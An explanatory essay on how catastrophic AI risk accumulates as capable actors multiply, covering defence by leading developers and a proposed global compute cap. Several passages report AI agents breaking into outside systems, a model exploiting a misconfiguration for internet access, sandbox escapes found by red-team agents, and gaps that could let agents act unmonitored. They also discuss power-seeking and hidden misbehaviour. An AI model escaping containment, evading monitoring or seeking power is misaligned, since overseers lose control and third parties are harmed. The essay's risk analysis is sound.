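Suppose five companies each have a model that could cause a catastrophe. Each company has a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophic failure that nobody corrects in time. If the companies fail independently, the chance that all five avoid this for ten years is 0.999^50, or about 95%.

What happens to that 95% if the number of companies grows?

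### Adding up the hazard

If there are N capable actors and each fails uncorrected at a yearly rate q, the *hazard* is N × q, the yearly rate of catastrophe given that none has occurred yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over a period, and the chance of getting through that period without a catastrophe is e^(−H).

H is accumulated hazard, not a probability, so it can be greater than 1. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year, H reaches 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

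For the five companies, H after ten years is 5 × 0.001 × 10, or 0.05. If N and q change over time, the sum becomes an integral:

P(no catastrophe by time T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ N(t) × q(t) dt)

Correction lowers q, the yearly chance that an actor's system makes a serious attempt to gain power that people fail to stop. Suppose each actor's system has a 2% chance per year of making such an attempt, and people stop 95% of attempts. Then q is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. If the number of actors doubles every year, people have to halve the share of attempts they miss every year to keep the hazard constant. After ten years they would have to stop about 99.995% of attempts.

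The table shows four cases over ten years, each starting with five actors and a q of 0.1%. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but a yearly doubling isn't an extreme assumption. The number of models released each year with training compute above 10^23 FLOP grew faster than that between 2020 and 2023.

| Case | Actors in year 10 | Each actor's yearly rate in year 10 | Chance of no catastrophe in ten years | Chance of no catastrophe ever, if the pattern continues |
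|---|---|---|---|---|
| N and q both constant | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0 |
| N doubles yearly, q constant | 5,120 | 1 in 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 0 |
| N doubles yearly, q halves | 5,120 | About 1 in a million | 95% | 0 |
| N doubles yearly, q falls to a quarter | 5,120 | About 1 in a billion | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the third case, every actor becomes a thousand times safer in ten years, but the world is no safer than it was with five actors. The hazard stays at 0.5% a year, so the chance of getting through a century is 61%, and over longer periods it falls toward zero.

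More generally, suppose N grows at a continuous rate g and q falls at a continuous rate d, from starting values N₀ and q₀. The hazard after t years is N₀q₀e^((g−d)t). If d is greater than g, the cumulative hazard stays finite and tends to:

N₀q₀ ÷ (d − g)

Otherwise it grows without limit. Doubling every year means g is about 0.69, and falling to a quarter means d is about 1.39. The limit in the fourth case is therefore 0.005 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.007.

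*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to technology as a whole. Civilisation can survive permanently only if cumulative risk is finite, which roughly means that the world has to keep getting safer. A low but constant hazard isn't enough. In one calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)*, economic growth pushes the yearly extinction hazard up towards a ceiling. Lowering the ceiling would delay extinction, but extinction is still certain eventually if the ceiling is above zero.

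Permanent survival is a very demanding standard, and the number of actors, N, can't double forever. If it started at five and doubled every year, there would be more actors than people after about 31 years. Once N stops growing, any steady percentage fall in q keeps the cumulative hazard finite. So q has to fall faster than N grows (d > g) mainly while the capability is spreading, which is when people have the least experience with it.

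### What a single probability hides

Carlsmith gives his disempowerment premise a probability of 40%. If we read this as the chance that correction fails, it corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, because e^(−0.51) is about 60%, the chance that correction succeeds. That hazard could arise at any time during the forecast period. The next table shows three ways to spread it over ten years.

| Pattern | Chance in year 1 | Chance in year 10, if none before | Chance in the following ten years, if none before |
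|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Hazard doubles every year | 0.05% | 23% | Nearly 100% |
| Hazard halves every year | 23% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

All three rows have a 40% chance of catastrophe in the first ten years. In the second row, where N doubles every year and q is constant, about half of the cumulative hazard falls in the final year. In the third row, correction is close to a one-time test, and anyone who gets through the first few years is probably safe.

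A good early record is weak evidence about which row we are in. If the number of actors starts at five and doubles every year while q stays at 0.1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% over the first five years and below 0.1% over the next five.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a published model of competition between AI developers, also puts most of the hazard late. Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It also assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. Together, these assumptions imply about a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months and, if none has happened by then, about a 65% chance in the last three. If a forecaster published only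 the 75% figure, readers couldn't tell how sharply the danger rises at the end.

### Civilisations whose members can end them

The same arithmetic appears in earlier work on other technologies. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members have the means to end it. He uses E for the number of people or groups with such means, and P for the chance per year that each one triggers them. The chance of surviving y years is:

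C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Half of all such civilisations end within about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. E, like N, is the number of actors, and P, like q, is the yearly chance that any one of them ends the civilisation. With five actors and a yearly chance of 0.1% each, the median is 139 years.

P covers every reason for triggering the technology, including hatred, incompetence and designs that fail dangerously. This makes the model relevant to correction, which mostly concerns accidents.

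For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilization, at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could make E far larger. He counted over 1.5 million names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. If E reached 10,000 and P, each person's yearly chance of using that ability, were only one in ten million, there would be a 1% chance of civilization ending within ten years. If a million hospital workers had the means, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk that low.

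Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms than write about genetic techniques. He has no data on P, so his prediction that human civilisation has a median of decades to centuries left depends on values he chose. He does establish how safe each actor has to be for a given E.

He also lets E grow. If a constant E would give a median of y₁ years, continuous growth at rate r shortens it to:

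y₂ = ln(1 + r × y₁) ÷ r

A median of 600 years falls to about 190 if E grows by 1% a year. If E doubles every year, the median for our five actors falls from 139 years to 6.6. At that rate of growth, the starting level of risk matters little, and making each actor twice as safe from the outset would raise the median by only about a year.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom presents a similar idea without a formula. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

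A few actors would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If they are one in a million, a handful of actors with a doomsday weapon probably includes none of them, but a billion would include about a thousand. Making such a weapon cheap is therefore dangerous even if almost everybody is decent.

The apocalyptic residual concerns deliberate destruction, which the correction premise leaves out. But the same reasoning applies to a residue of careless actors, and carelessness is much more common than a wish to end civilisation. Bostrom also gives examples of actors whose incentives lead them to run a risk. In one, the Manhattan Project's leaders learn that a nuclear test has a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and they go ahead because they fear Germany will get the bomb first.

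Sotos assumes that the first failure ends everything, but Bostrom's examples show that this depends on the technology. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, it would probably take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation, whereas one small group with a sufficiently bad pathogen would be enough. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks from AI.

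Suppose the world could absorb some uncorrected failures, so that it takes ten to cause a catastrophe, and that failures still occur independently. With a yearly doubling and a constant q, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years rises from under 0.1% to about 79%. But it falls to about 8% after one more year, because the eleventh year brings as many new failures as the first ten combined. In this example, resilience only delays the problem unless people learn enough from early failures to lower q.

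### Risks that last and risks that pass

Whether correction must continue also depends on what creates the risk. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a particular state, so harm becomes more likely the longer we stay in it, as with asteroid impacts. A *step risk*, or *transition risk*, comes from moving to a new state and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The page traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and names AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk.

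That view treats the arrival of very capable AI as a single event that humanity has to get through once. If each actor's first use of a dangerous model is instead a separate event, the number of events grows with the number of actors. Suppose each actor runs a 0.1% risk when it first uses such a model and no risk afterwards. If 5,120 actors eventually do this, the chance that all of them get through is 0.6%. The world therefore has to keep meeting the requirement until new actors stop arriving, even though each actor has to meet it only once.

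Recent models include both state risk and step risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), state risk accrues per unit of time spent at a capability level, and step risk accrues per unit of capability gained. State risk makes up half of the total hazard in its reference case, as it does in Gan's, but nobody has evidence for that share. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that if developers pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

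Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that permanent stagnation would be fatal if technology already poses a state risk, because the hazard would never reach zero. In the later version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive, because growth can improve safety technology and make societies richer and willing to pay more for safety.

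Their optimism requires the hazard to fall eventually. They acknowledge Thorstad's complaint that people who believe we are living through a temporary "time of perils" have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. They answer that growing wealth makes safety more worthwhile. But in their model one planner sets everyone's level of safety, whereas the spread of AI capabilities gives that decision to more and more separate actors.

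### When failures share a cause

The formula treats failures as independent, which is clearly wrong for copies of the same open-weight model because they share the same weights and any flaws in them.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model never seeks power, whoever owns it, and a 50% chance that it fails uncorrected at a rate of 0.2% a year for each owner. The average rate is still 0.1%. If the number of owners starts at five and doubles every year, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 50%, compared with under 0.1% if the rate were known to be 0.1%. The chance is this much higher because a model that never seeks power causes no catastrophe however many owners it has, although catastrophe is almost certain if the rate is 0.2%.

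Sotos claims that variation in P can only shorten a civilisation's life. He is right if actors differ from one another and their average P is known, and a single actor certain to trigger the technology would be enough to end the civilisation. But such variation hardly matters when every actor's chance is small. Uncertainty about a rate that all the actors share lengthens the civilisation's life instead, as the example shows.

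When every copy of a model shares the same flaw, correction is close to a one-time requirement. If the developer tests whether the model seeks power and releases it only if it doesn't, all the copies are safe. Gan describes an extreme version in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. All the laboratories then work from one shared frontier with a single hazard, so the number of laboratories no longer affects the calculation.

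Owners can retrain their copies, so each altered version has to be assessed again. New models also keep arriving, and each one adds risk. If ten models each have an independent 50% chance of being harmless, the chance that all ten are harmless is about 0.1%. If a shared flaw makes thousands of copies fail on the same day, people may be unable to stop failures they could easily have handled one at a time.

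Shared causes of failure matter even more when safety depends on backups. An actor with two monitoring systems that each miss 1% of dangerous behaviour might expect both to miss only 0.01%. If the systems have the same blind spot, both miss 1%, and q is a hundred times higher than the actor believes. Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which is about keeping people alive in space habitats, calculates how often two independent units would fail together, but the figure is "before common-cause failures". Nuclear risk assessments include those failures explicitly.

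### Whether safety spreads as fast as capability

Later actors could be more or less careful than the first ones. Carlsmith expects some to be overconfident or beyond the reach of regulators. But later actors can also learn from earlier incidents and use better tools, and they may run their models much less. A hobbyist who uses a model for an hour a week creates fewer opportunities for failure than a company that runs a million copies, so counting each as one actor exaggerates how much the spread of models adds to risk. If risk depended only on total computation, dividing the same computation among more owners would not increase the risk unless the new owners were worse at correction.

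Competition could also make existing actors less careful. In one version of his model, Gan divides a fixed hazard among the laboratories, so adding a laboratory creates no extra risk if they all keep working at the same speed. But each laboratory races harder as competitors join, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. In another version, each laboratory brings its own fixed hazard. Laboratories may slow down as their number grows from one to five, but total risk still increases in every case he calculates.

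These percentages depend on a scenario that Gan adjusted to produce 75% with three laboratories, so their direction is more informative than their exact values. That direction gives a reason to doubt that q will fall by itself as N rises.

Gan's model also includes safety research, which lets us compare d with g. In the model, a year of research at the baseline level reduces the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. If q fell at that rate for every actor, the decline would outpace any growth in N below about 2.8-fold a year. But Gan fitted the figure to a judgement about how much a particular regulatory scheme would reduce risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* warns that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, so we don't know whether d exceeds g.

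The comparison also assumes that every actor benefits from the research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish safety efforts that cover many activities at once from those that each laboratory has to repeat. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people no matter how many biological experiments are run, while protective equipment has to be in every laboratory. A training method that reliably prevented power-seeking would be somewhere in between, because researchers would only have to discover it once but every developer would have to use it.

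If 99% of actors adopt such a method and it works perfectly, the hazard immediately falls by a factor of 100. But if the number of actors keeps doubling every year and 1% of newcomers don't adopt it, the hazard returns to its old level in 6.6 years. A fixed adoption rate below 100% reduces the hazard at first but doesn't change how fast it grows.

The safe method can make correction a one-time requirement again only if the share of actors without it shrinks faster than the total number of actors grows, or if no one can build the capability without it. The second could happen if the safe method were also the cheapest way to build a capable system, which is roughly the top of Carlsmith's scale of competitive safety. Safeguards that an owner can train away wouldn't meet this second condition.

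### When one success ends the exposure

This changes if one success can bring everyone's q to zero. Gan stops counting hazard once the takeoff period is complete. He suggests that an AI system better than the best human experts, and still under control, could help align its successors. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would have the same effect by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system. Bostrom allows for a less drastic version, in which protective technology closes a vulnerability by making it reasonably affordable to stop the harm. He says the world is permanently vulnerable if no such protection is possible and nobody forgets how to do the damage.

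Correction is then a one-time requirement for the world as a whole, but every capable actor has to meet it until a success ends all exposure. If the number of actors starts at five and doubles every year, and q stays at 0.1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe until the success arrives is 95% for a three-year wait. It falls to 80% for five years, 40% for seven, and less than 0.1% for ten, even though the success itself is assumed to be certain.

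## When the leading developers can protect everyone else

Someone other than a dangerous model's owner can correct it. Suppose a careless company's model tries to copy itself onto a hospital's servers. If the hospital has fixed every flaw the model can exploit, the attempt fails whether or not the company was watching. Protection like this lowers q, the yearly chance of an uncorrected catastrophic failure, for every actor, including those nobody has heard of.

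The best argument against requiring every actor to correct AI risks is that the leading developers can protect everyone else. They usually reach a dangerous capability first, and they keep stronger models than anyone who reaches it later, because better chips and methods improve their models too. They can therefore anticipate the danger and build defences before the capability spreads. If they always do this in time, correction must still continue, but it falls on a few leaders and the people who install their defences.

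### Defence by the leaders

Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors could offer security tools that detect and respond to attacks by weaker models. Even after better models stop being much more useful, the largest investors can still run many more copies than an individual can, or run them faster. Their advantage is greatest against individuals and much smaller against an authoritarian state or an irresponsible company with a large budget. Large investors may also have little reason to defend other people, so governments might have to pay them to do it.

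In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the delay before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the capability is widely available. Better forecasts and delayed releases both lengthen the buffer. Much of the work to do in the meantime, such as training staff at power and water companies or stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't involve AI.

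*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how society could reduce the harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. For an attack on a power grid, *avoidance* makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through agreements to prosecute attackers across borders. *Defence* makes the attack less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and patch flaws. *Remedy* limits the damage, for instance with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. Society then has to check whether these measures work and look for new risks.

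Toner and Bernardi's group write mostly about people who misuse AI. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to AI systems with dangerous aims of their own. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger every racer. He hoped that cautious developers would together always be able to stop incautious ones from releasing misaligned systems, or stop those systems from causing a catastrophe.

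Cautious developers can't protect everyone else by giving up AI, because incautious developers would then probably end up with the strongest systems. They have to stay ahead without moving so fast that they cause a disaster themselves. Karnofsky wants them to deploy a system urgently once they are confident it is safe. Widely used safe systems could find security holes before rogue systems do, and could compete with those systems for money and allies.

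### How long the lead has to be

Let L be the time between a leader reaching a dangerous capability and other actors getting it. During that time, somebody has to recognise the danger (r), build a defence (b) and get people to install it (s). The defence is ready in time if:

r + b + s ≤ L

Suppose it takes two months to recognize a danger, one to build a defense and six to install it, while open-weight copies of the model appear after six months. Owners then have a dangerous model for three months before the defense is in place. If there are 1,000 owners, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative hazard over those three months is 0.25, which means a 22% chance of catastrophe. If a new capability brought the same three-month gap every year, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 8%.

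If installation took three months instead of six, there would be no such period. The number of owners would then not matter, if the defence worked perfectly. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a lead is useful only if defenders can act before it runs out. A developer six months ahead of everyone else may protect nobody if its customers take a year to update their software.

### Relative and absolute danger

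The argument also assumes that a stronger defender can hold off a weaker attacker. Let A be the capability of the attacking system and D the capability of the defending systems.

- Danger is *relative* if an attack succeeds only when A is large enough compared with D.
- Danger is *absolute* if an attack succeeds once A passes some fixed level, however large D is.

If a model's danger depends on how its capabilities compare with the defenders', a model that is dangerous this year can become harmless as the defenders improve. The leading developers then need to watch only the few actors near the frontier. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the leading developers have to deal with everyone who can reach that level, and the number of such actors keeps growing.

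Toner makes a similar distinction between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. Her examples of fixed capabilities are helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. She has heard people reply that the latest model can always defend against anything less advanced. She thinks this can partly work in some cases and should be one part of using the buffer well.

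Good defenses can change the level at which danger becomes absolute. A city with good masks, disease monitoring and spare hospital beds can survive an outbreak that would devastate an unprepared one. A better model at a leading developer doesn't provide these defenses by itself, so against an absolute danger, a lead mainly gives people time to prepare.

A system that seeks power may also have several ways to get it, such as hacking, earning money, persuading people or threatening them with a weapon. Defenders who can block all but one of these may still lose, because a capable system can choose the one that works. A single absolute danger can therefore make the whole strategy fail, even if every other danger is relative.

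### Software and biology

Leading developers are best placed to protect everyone else in cyber defence. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, who can fix it. One update can then protect millions of computers against anyone who tries to use that flaw. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if frontier systems find and fix flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them.

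But a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 produced its attacks on Firefox. Some machines never get updates. So even in software, the advantage depends on how quickly people install what the leaders provide.

Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defenders also have to test, manufacture and distribute a cure, possibly to billions of people, while an attacker may need to make only a small amount of a pathogen that spreads by itself. A better model could speed up some of these steps, but people would still have to run trials and build factories.

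Defenders can instead try to keep attackers from getting materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can control laboratory equipment. Toner adds vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, which defenders could develop before knowing what an attacker will make. These measures don't require a better model than the attacker's, but they take time and money, and an outbreak could begin wherever the controls are weakest.

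Toner says explicitly that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines. Some of the same defenses could still help against an AI system acting on its own, since fixing a software flaw prevents both criminals and AI systems from exploiting it, and a DNA company can refuse orders from either.

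Defences against attack would do little in one example from Bernardi and colleagues. Companies, governments and armies voluntarily hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody can effectively check what it decides. The suggested remedies include human approval for high-stakes decisions, and agencies with the power to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles. A stronger model might help auditors notice the problem, but each organisation would still have to be willing to take power back.

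### Restricted access in 2026

The leading developers tried part of this strategy in 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, its powerful hacking model, out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that this arrangement was still in place in mid-November. Other US companies also restricted their most capable cyber systems.

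It is hard to tell how much this achieved, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened if Anthropic had released the model. Attackers had other models, and the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's against organisations in 14 countries. This is consistent with the restrictions having kept the best tools away from criminals. But criminals evidently found a model behind the frontier worth using, which suggests that many targets still had weaknesses they could exploit with it.

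OpenAI provided a more direct example of defence when it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while testing its own security. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI disclosed it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had already fixed the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so users went without the fix for more than half a year, about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones.

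A more serious test began in December, after leading AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a significant threat, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies urged organisations to switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. In The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*, Cloudflare's chief executive said he had been briefed but couldn't yet share all the details. In a second statement, the government said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

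In some ways, this is how an adaptation buffer should work. The companies found a danger early, told the government and warned everyone else without publishing instructions. But Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere aim to finish the upgrade by the start of 2031. If other developers could reproduce the discoveries within a year, many systems would stay exposed for three years or more. However, the discoveries may be harder to reproduce than a benchmark score is to match, and practical attacks might need a powerful quantum computer.

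The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, and upgrading the encryption later won't protect what they have collected. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, may also have weaknesses. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a discovery that could affect its long-term security, although the company and outside cryptographers thought the practical impact was small.

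### Pauses that bound only one developer

Restricting a finished model does nothing about risks during its training. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the resulting pause in training the same day.

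OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then moved training offline and had teams of AI agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the problems the agents found. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

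Anthropic's models had also attacked outside websites over the summer. The company's best-documented delay came later, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted stronger safeguards first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, security and related work, and it continued smaller-scale research.

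Amodei worried mainly that AI systems could build better versions of themselves faster than people could supervise, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). Anthropic therefore also introduced a rule against using a new model to speed up further development in the first 14 days after training.

None of these decisions bound anyone else. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, the same month OpenAI paused some of its training. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The proposal concerned future systems and did not include a matching delay. Amodei argued that only a law could ensure wide compliance.

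Other developers did hold back in different ways, but they didn't stop training. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the full model's weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson link this wider shift to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The companies may have been responding to that proposal or to the dangers that worried OpenAI and Anthropic.

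DeepSeek published conditions for releasing weights in December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes them as rules for future models, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out three tiers:

| The new model's capability | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
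| At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek must analyse its red lines, reduce risks, test the model without safeguards and give explicit approval |
| At or above the global frontier | DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well short of its red lines |

These tiers compare a model with its rivals, so the same model can fall from the top tier to the bottom as others improve. This makes sense if a model's danger depends on how it compares with other models, but if it depends only on what the model can do, a bottom-tier model could still be dangerous. A stronger open model would already be available, although the rules then depend on whoever released that model having checked it properly.

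A voluntary pause can also shorten the lead that defenders rely on. If a developer is six months ahead and stops for six weeks while its competitors continue, it loses about a quarter of its lead. The developer will then have less time to prepare defences against the next capability before competitors reach it too. Competitors will still reach the capabilities the developer already has on the same dates as before. If they depend on the developer's models for training material, the pause may slow them as well.

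Competitors may not all agree to slow down together. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, rejected the common view that developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, some would keep going even if their rivals stopped, so a cautious leader can't count on others to copy its pause.

Government restrictions may slow followers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced computing power in overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that this could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until at least early 2027. Moonshot's major releases, now roughly six months apart, could be more than a year apart if the company lost all such access. Such delays would give defenders more time before new models arrive,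 but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

### When the protectors are part of the danger

The leading developers' own systems may need correcting first, since they are the most capable. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

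Pilz and colleagues note that if advanced models are difficult to control, developers will also struggle to use them for defence. Developers might not notice the problem if, as Karnofsky fears, training has taught a system to hide its bad behaviour. A leading developer could then give a dangerous system access to thousands of networks while trying to protect them.

One reply is that defenders don't always need the most ambitious systems. A program that only searches code for flaws needs no long-term goals, and people can check the flaws it reports. Outsiders can also examine a few leading developers, as METR and Redwood did, much more closely than they could examine thousands of owners. The 2026 incidents show that leading developers can lose control of their agents but can also stop them before the damage becomes catastrophic. This is only modestly reassuring, because a more capable system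 might be harder to notice or stop.

Defences may also reach people too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the well-understood dangers of smoking. AI could create new problems faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage could be permanent. Toner accepts that her strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once, but she argues that it can still be better than trying to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands indefinitely.

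Even a successful protector could gain a troubling amount of power. Pilz and colleagues write that AI cyber defences might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, while protection against manipulation might involve monitoring private messages. A company that provided both could see a great deal of sensitive information and shut down much of what other people rely on, and a government that controlled the company would have the same power.

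Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns about the downsides of extreme government measures. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspections, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can control. A permanent AI protector might need broader powers, because software is much easier to hide and copy.

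Societal adaptation may not need a single protector, because local governments, hospitals and software companies can all strengthen their own defences. Toner considers this an advantage over a strategy that depends on one huge feat of international coordination. But adaptation spreads the work across many organisations, and some will do it late or badly. These organisations may also need access to the leading developers' best models, and each organisation that gets access is another place where a model could be misused or escape.

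## What restraint on every actor would take, and why it gets harder

If defenders can't protect everyone from a dangerous model, governments could try to stop anyone from building it. If they succeeded, there would be no model to correct, but the ban's enforcers would have to stop every possible builder, in every country, for as long as the danger lasted. The need to cover every actor, and to keep doing so, would pass from the owners of AI models to those enforcers.

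No government can restrain every developer by itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It estimates that if the US and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

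### A cap on training and a register of chips

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of training compute. Scher's group, four researchers at MIRI, drafted a much more detailed version. In their plan, the US and China would lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

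| Activity | Proposed threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Small training runs | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

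Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group with that many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it could run small experiments unobserved but would struggle to break the ban. Countries would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them into monitored data centres.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. Kimi K2.5, the open model from January 2026, took nearly six times as much compute. By the rough cost estimate used earlier, a training run at the cap costs about half a million dollars, so the ban would cover many small companies as well as the leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators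 should revise.

People could still use existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still allow models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use, or repeat some of the work an operator had declared and check whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

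A cap on compute achieves little if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them regularly.

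The US and China wouldn't have to trust each other or the new agency, because each would use its own satellites and intelligence services to check compliance. Both would also protect whistleblowers, and they could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours. But the draft requires such an inspection to have the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the US and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, although the other would learn a good deal from the refusal.

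Countries that built forbidden systems anyway would face sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on their data centres.

### How the limits wear away

Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to impose a similar one before they decide they want to. He also judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Barnett's judgement | What could go wrong |
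|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need much less training compute, or that gain much more from extra computation while running; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip factories that nobody can track; training across many small clusters; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
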